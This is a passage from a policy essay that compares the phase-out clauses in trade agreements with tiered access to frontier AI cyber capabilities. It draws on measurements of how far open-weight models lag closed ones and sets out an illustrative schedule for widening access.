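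More than half the agreements she analysed commit governments to negotiating further market opening later. Such a clause obliges them to meet, but not to open anything. It is weaker than even the services reviews, which at least require members to ask whether the original reason for an exemption still applies.

### Caps and periodic reviews

A treaty can also limit how much each government may exclude. The African Continental Free Trade Area, which nearly every African country has signed, does this with limits that governments negotiated after the signing ceremony of 2018:

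| Category | Largest share of tariff lines | Time to remove tariffs | Time for least developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | 90% or more | 5 years | 10 years |
| Sensitive products | 7% | 10 years | 13 years |
| Excluded products | 3% | no date | no date |

A country with 6,000 tariff lines could thus treat 420 as sensitive and exclude 180. The excluded products can also account for at most 10% of the country's imports from the rest of Africa. Without this second cap, a government could fit most of its trade into 3% of its lines, a weakness of line counts that ASEAN's lists had shown.

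A government can also exclude its most heavily protected products while using almost none of its allowance under the value cap, because a product whose tariff stops all imports adds nothing to the import figures. Neither cap requires a government to remove products from the excluded group, so one that stays within both could keep the same 180 lines there indefinitely.

It is too early to judge the results. Trade under the agreement formally opened in January 2021, but little took place until a small group of countries began a pilot scheme in October 2022. Even for countries that started on time, the ten years for sensitive products run until 2031.

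The eight members of the South Asian Free Trade Area, in force since January 2006, relied more on reviews. They planned to cut tariffs on each other's goods in steps to zero or near zero by 2016, except for products on their sensitive lists. Ministers were to review these lists every four years with the aim of shortening them.

Pakistan's list had 1,169 products, Afghanistan's 1,072 and Sri Lanka's 1,042. If these are six-digit product groups, of which there are a little over 5,000, each country kept about a fifth of them out of the scheme. Several countries had separate lists for poorer partners. India excluded 695 products from richer neighbours but only 25 from the least developed ones, while Bangladesh's two lists were almost the same length, as were Nepal's.

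Around 2011 some governments did shorten their lists:

| Country | Products before | Products after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, for richer partners | 1,241 | 993 | 20.0% |
| Nepal, for richer partners | 1,295 | 1,036 | 20.0% |
| Pakistan | 1,169 | 936 | 19.9% |

The three governments were probably working to a common target of one fifth, since they are unlikely to have chosen the same fraction independently. That suggests the review achieved something, unlike the reviews in services. Bhutan, whose list had only 150 products, had no plans to cut it.

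But cutting one fifth of what remains is slow. If Pakistan had repeated the cut every four years, its list would have gone from 936 products to about 750 and then 600, and would have taken 12 years from the first cut to fall below half its original length. Such a list also never quite empties, whereas ASEAN's rule removed one fifth of the original list each year, which empties it in five steps. As with any target based on the number of product lines, Pakistan could also have met its target by removing products that nobody was trying to sell it.

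### What went with what

| Rule | Where governments used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic end date, extension ruled out | Textile quotas | Ended on time, with little opening beforehand |
| Ten years "in principle", with reviews | Services exemptions | Still under review after 28 years |
| Review every four years, aimed at shorter lists | South Asian sensitive lists | Cuts of about one fifth in three countries |
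| Cap on number and trade value | African excluded products | Too early to tell |
| Promise to negotiate further | Over half of the agreements Crawford analysed | Not measured |

The order is consistent with firm rules working better than soft ones. The contrast between the two WTO limits is especially suggestive because largely the same governments agreed to both at the same time, for the same ten years.

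The comparison still cannot prove that the wording made the difference. Developing countries had wanted the textile quotas gone for decades, and they accepted new WTO rules on patents and services partly in exchange. Keeping the quotas would have put the rest of that bargain at risk for the importers. A services exemption usually affects a few foreign companies in one sector, so other governments had less reason to work to end it. Textiles might still have opened on time, and the services exemptions might still have survived, even with a softer clause for textiles and a firmer one for services.

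Governments choose the rules they agree to, and one that expects to be able to open a market will accept a firm date more easily than one that does not. When the market opens, it will look as though the date caused the opening. ASEAN's members openly fitted the terms to their expectations when they gave rice looser terms than other farm products. The agreements are too few, and differ too much in members, products and period, to separate the effect of a rule from governments' reasons for choosing it.

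A better test would follow the same product in agreements between similar partners, where some agreements set an automatic end date for the exclusion and others require only a review. Crawford's collection of schedules could show what governments promised. The WTO's transparency procedure provides for governments to report on how they carried out each agreement, and these reports could show what they did.

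## How far the trade comparison fits AI access

In the trade cases, restrictions with firm end dates ended more often than those without. Expecting the same of AI access takes an argument with several steps:

1. Trade agreements and AI access programmes both sort items by sensitivity.
2. Both promise to open the sensitive items later.
3. Those who gain from delay are few and organised, while those who lose are many and scattered.
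4. In that situation, a restriction tends to last if it has no end date and costs nothing to keep.
5. AI restrictions with no end date and no cost will therefore tend to last.

The argument depends on how alike the two systems really are, and the trade evidence for step 4 is suggestive at best.

### What "sensitive" means

AI access programmes, like trade schedules, sort by sensitivity. Toh and Jain contrast their tiers with "capability-invariant access", under which a teaching aid and a frontier model would be available on the same terms. But AI capabilities and farm products are sensitive for different reasons. ASEAN governments put farm products on the Sensitive List because imports would hurt their own farmers. A developer restricts help with exploits because criminals would use it against third parties, such as a hospital and its patients.

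A tariff makes buyers pay more so that local producers can earn more, which is usually a good reason to end it on time. But an AI restriction may protect far more people than it inconveniences. The argument is therefore a reason to expect AI restrictions to last, but not a reason to expect them to last too long.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some evidence on whether third parties benefited from the limits on Mythos Preview. It compares 13 organisations that had early access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the 13 more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers find it, but the number of flaws they exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, largely because the organisations published many more flaws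 that nobody had attacked. So the programme apparently helped defenders without helping attackers. However, the study cannot show how many attacks general access would have caused, which one would need to know to judge the restriction.

### What developers promise

The promise of later opening is also weaker in AI. A tariff cut has a clear end point, in ASEAN's case a rate of 0–5% for every importer. AI developers have mostly promised to admit more vetted users, which they can do without opening the capability to the public. In biology, OpenAI has not promised general access to GPT-Rosalind. The comparison therefore fits cybersecurity best, and there it fits the move from named partners to vetted users better than any later step.

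### Who gains from delay

Malaysia's car tariff protected two carmakers that the government controlled. The closest equivalents in AI are the developer and the partners it admits first.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI and also competes with its customers. If the company keeps a stronger model for selected partners, it can earn extra profits that competition among ordinary models does not erode. These profits depend on τ, the gap between the restricted model and the ordinary one, and κ, how exclusive the partners' access is. Besanson wants regulators to require transparency about tiers and "release-pathway discipline". The paper is theoretical and assumes a single dominant provider. It shows that a developer could profit from delaying wider release, but it does not show that any developer has done so for that reason.

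The partners did gain from Mythos. In Mosk's data, the average organisation with early access went from publishing about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32. The advantage over comparable firms was smaller than the Chinese comparison suggests. Disclosures increased by about 40% when measured against 26 large firms outside China, according to a summary reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

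Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' code stayed in the field after the launch, although it had seemed likely to hurt them because they earn bounties by reporting flaws. They reported 57% fewer flaws in the partners' code, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline in reports on the partners' code may have begun before the launch, and Mosk did not measure the researchers' earnings.

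The gains from early access were thus concentrated, but there is no sign that the partners lobbied to keep others out. The lobbying Axios reported came from organisations that wanted access. Some of those left out, such as Comcast, are also large and well organised, and a developer that delays release gives up sales. The third step of the argument is therefore its weakest. A better explanation for lasting AI restrictions may be that a developer or official expects more blame for an attack than for a delay. Restrictions would then last even if nobody profited from them.

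### What excluded users can do

A government that breaks a tariff promise may have to compensate the affected country or lose a concession in return. Singapore got compensation over Philippine plastics, and Indonesia withheld its lower tariff from Malaysian cars. If OpenAI denies access to a freelance security researcher, the researcher has no concession to withdraw in response.

Excluded governments are in a stronger position, but most proposals on their behalf so far rely on persuasion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, urges governments that host AI developers to encourage access schemes for allied countries. Under these schemes, national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders would keep their access even if general access were cut.

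Customers can also leave. The security company Hacktron tested eight models on its own code-review system because it considered dependence on frontier models risky, since a government might restrict a model or a developer might add hidden safeguards that made it worse at security work. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still trailed the best models narrowly. Losing such customers costs a developer some revenue, but it also moves legitimate users to models that nobody monitors.

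The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear to be a counterexample, because they had no end date yet lasted only 18 days. The disruption they caused helps explain why they ended so soon, since Americans lost access too. The argument concerns restrictions that cause little disruption while in place, such as a tier that most customers never notice.

An AI agreement might be easier to enforce than a trade one because there are few developers. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay from China Focus, argues that American tariffs and export controls failed because firms rerouted their trade, whereas only about two dozen organisations in the United States and China build frontier models. Two dozen organisations could also agree on a schedule more easily than 50,000 exporters. But open-weight models offer a way around restrictions, much as third countries do for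 exporters, and the essay accepts that these models are leaving less time to introduce such rules.

### A changing list and irreversible releases

Rice in 2026 is the same product as rice in 1999, so a government can promise a tariff on it years ahead. A list of AI models goes out of date within months, and each new model can refill the restricted tier, as GPT-6 Cyber did in November.

A developer could reduce this problem by listing abilities instead of models. An entry might cover any model scoring up to 45% on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra, at 42.4%, would fall under that entry and follow its timetable, while GPT-6 Cyber, at 48.5%, would need a new entry. But tests also become outdated as models improve. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, and five months after Mythos Preview launched, OpenAI reported 100% for Astra, so a list based on that test could not have distinguished Astra from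 anything stronger.

A mistaken tariff cut is also easier to reverse than some AI releases. Arroyo's orders let the Philippines restore its plastics tariffs if a new plant opened. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights. Any timetable for wider access should therefore cover only hosted use and treat publishing the weights as a separate decision. Even if a developer withholds its weights, another company can publish an equally capable model.

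### How soon open-weight models catch up

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would be six if the open model had to score higher outright.

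*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

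Two other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study of 291 offensive tasks found a gap of 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
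| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap than in 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate had risen from three months to four, and the October cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range.

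Suppose a developer restricts a new cyber capability for twelve months. If anyone can download a model with a similar capability four to seven months after the restriction begins, the restriction outlasts the developer's exclusivity by five to eight months.

The same calculation for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, gives a catch-up date between early August and early November. This fits the view of Lambert (2026), who thinks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos by the autumn. In early December, Anthropic still limited its least filtered Mythos access to a small group.

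### Limits of the estimate

These lags mostly predate the largest recent jump in capabilities. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The result also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to estimate when a restriction in biology becomes pointless.

Models with similar average scores can perform differently on the hardest attacks, and those attacks are the main reason for restricting the models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That makes it hard to accept the claim in the title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, at least as of June.

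By November the gap was smaller but still visible. Mediafax reported that, in tests by Vals on simulated company networks, a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives, compared with 73% for a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. AISI's simulations also had no active defenders.

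The starting date is another problem. Epoch AI notes that developers do not always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Both would make the true gap longer. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which might make the true gap shorter.

Price is unlikely to extend the developer's advantage. A long attack simulation cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

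The end of exclusivity also doesn't prove that general access would be harmless. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. He became less sure after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He says he is not a security expert, and the disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports more direct evidence of the risk. GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

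If attackers can do this with a free model, defenders urgently need tools at least as good. The lag is therefore a strong reason to admit more vetted defenders within months. It is a weaker reason to remove the filters for everyone, because a convenient hosted service could still help criminals who lack the skill or equipment to run their own model.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration with invented dates and rules. It covers one capability, which is writing an exploit for a known flaw and testing it on the user's own copy of the software. The vetted stages open after four and seven months, to match AISI's range.

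| Date | Who gets access | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Named maintainers of widely used software | Not applicable |
| 1 May 2027 | Every organisation that meets published criteria | Access opens |
| 1 August 2027 | Every individual who meets published criteria | Access opens |
| 1 January 2028 | All customers, if an independent reviewer agrees | The restriction stays, and the reviewer must publish a decision within 30 days |

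The rules for delay borrow from ASEAN's protocol of 2000, but add the maximum length that it lacked:

- The developer must request a delay at least 60 days ahead, giving the test result or incident behind it, the planned repair and a new date.
- The reviewer, perhaps a government testing institute, decides within 45 days and publishes its reasons without details that would help attackers. If it misses the deadline before a vetted stage, the request fails.
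- A delay lasts at most three months and does not move later dates. Another delay needs a new request with new evidence.
- Those kept waiting get a safer substitute, such as a free scan of their own code. This takes the place of trade compensation.
- In an emergency, the developer can suspend access at once but must file a request within a week.
- If an open-weight model matches the capability in the reviewer's tests, the reviewer has 30 days to decide whether to bring the remaining dates forward.
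- The reviewer re-examines any restriction left after January 2028 once a year, and the developer has to justify it again each time.

Suppose that in May 2027 testers apply as individuals with forged documents, and half of them pass the identity check. The developer asks for a delay on 1 June. The reviewer has until 16 July to answer and can postpone individual access until 1 November at the latest. Organisations admitted in May keep their access, because the failure does not concern them. Independent researchers get free scans while they wait, and if the developer fixes the check by September, it can admit them then. The decision on general access stays on 1 January.

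Now suppose the identity checks work, but on 10 June a rival publishes the weights of a model that the reviewer finds equally capable. By 10 July the reviewer must decide whether to move the dates. It should probably admit vetted individuals at once, since attackers already have the capability and the delay now mostly holds back researchers. General access is a harder decision because it would also help criminals who could not run the rival's model themselves. If the rival's model is equal only on short tasks, as GLM-5.2 was to Opus 4.6, the reviewer could open help with single exploits and keep help with longer attacks restricted.

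If the rival instead offers its model only to vetted customers, attackers gain nothing and the dates should stay the same. The first developer may disagree because it is losing customers, which is one reason for someone else to judge whether the models are equivalent and whether attackers can get them.

The schedule would bind only the developers that accept it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary framework does not appear to cover open-source models so far. Even if one developer followed every date, another company's release could make the restriction useless.

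### The case against fixed dates

The most serious objection is that a fixed date could force an unsafe release. Nobody choosing dates in January can know how strong the safeguards will be in August, or whether hospitals will have repaired their systems. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A government that opens its plastics market too early can compensate the producers and restore the tariff, but it cannot undo a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A deadline might also tempt a developer to choose an easy safety test so it can say it finished on time.

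This is a good reason not to let AI access restrictions end automatically, as the textile quotas did. An expiry rule can require a public decision instead. On the expiry date, the developer must produce its evidence, and someone outside the company must either widen access or keep the capability restricted and publish the reasons.

The weakness of this reply is that a duty to decide can turn into routine renewal, as the reviews of services exemptions did. A reviewer who fears blame for an attack will find it easy to refuse every year. The illustration therefore opens the two vetted stages automatically, since the developer knows those users, monitors them and can remove them. It requires a decision only for general access, where those controls are weaker.

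Developers might respond by setting distant dates or by no longer promising wider access. Outsiders could at least see distant dates and compare them with the measured lag. Openly restricting access indefinitely would also be more candid than promising wider access and not providing it.
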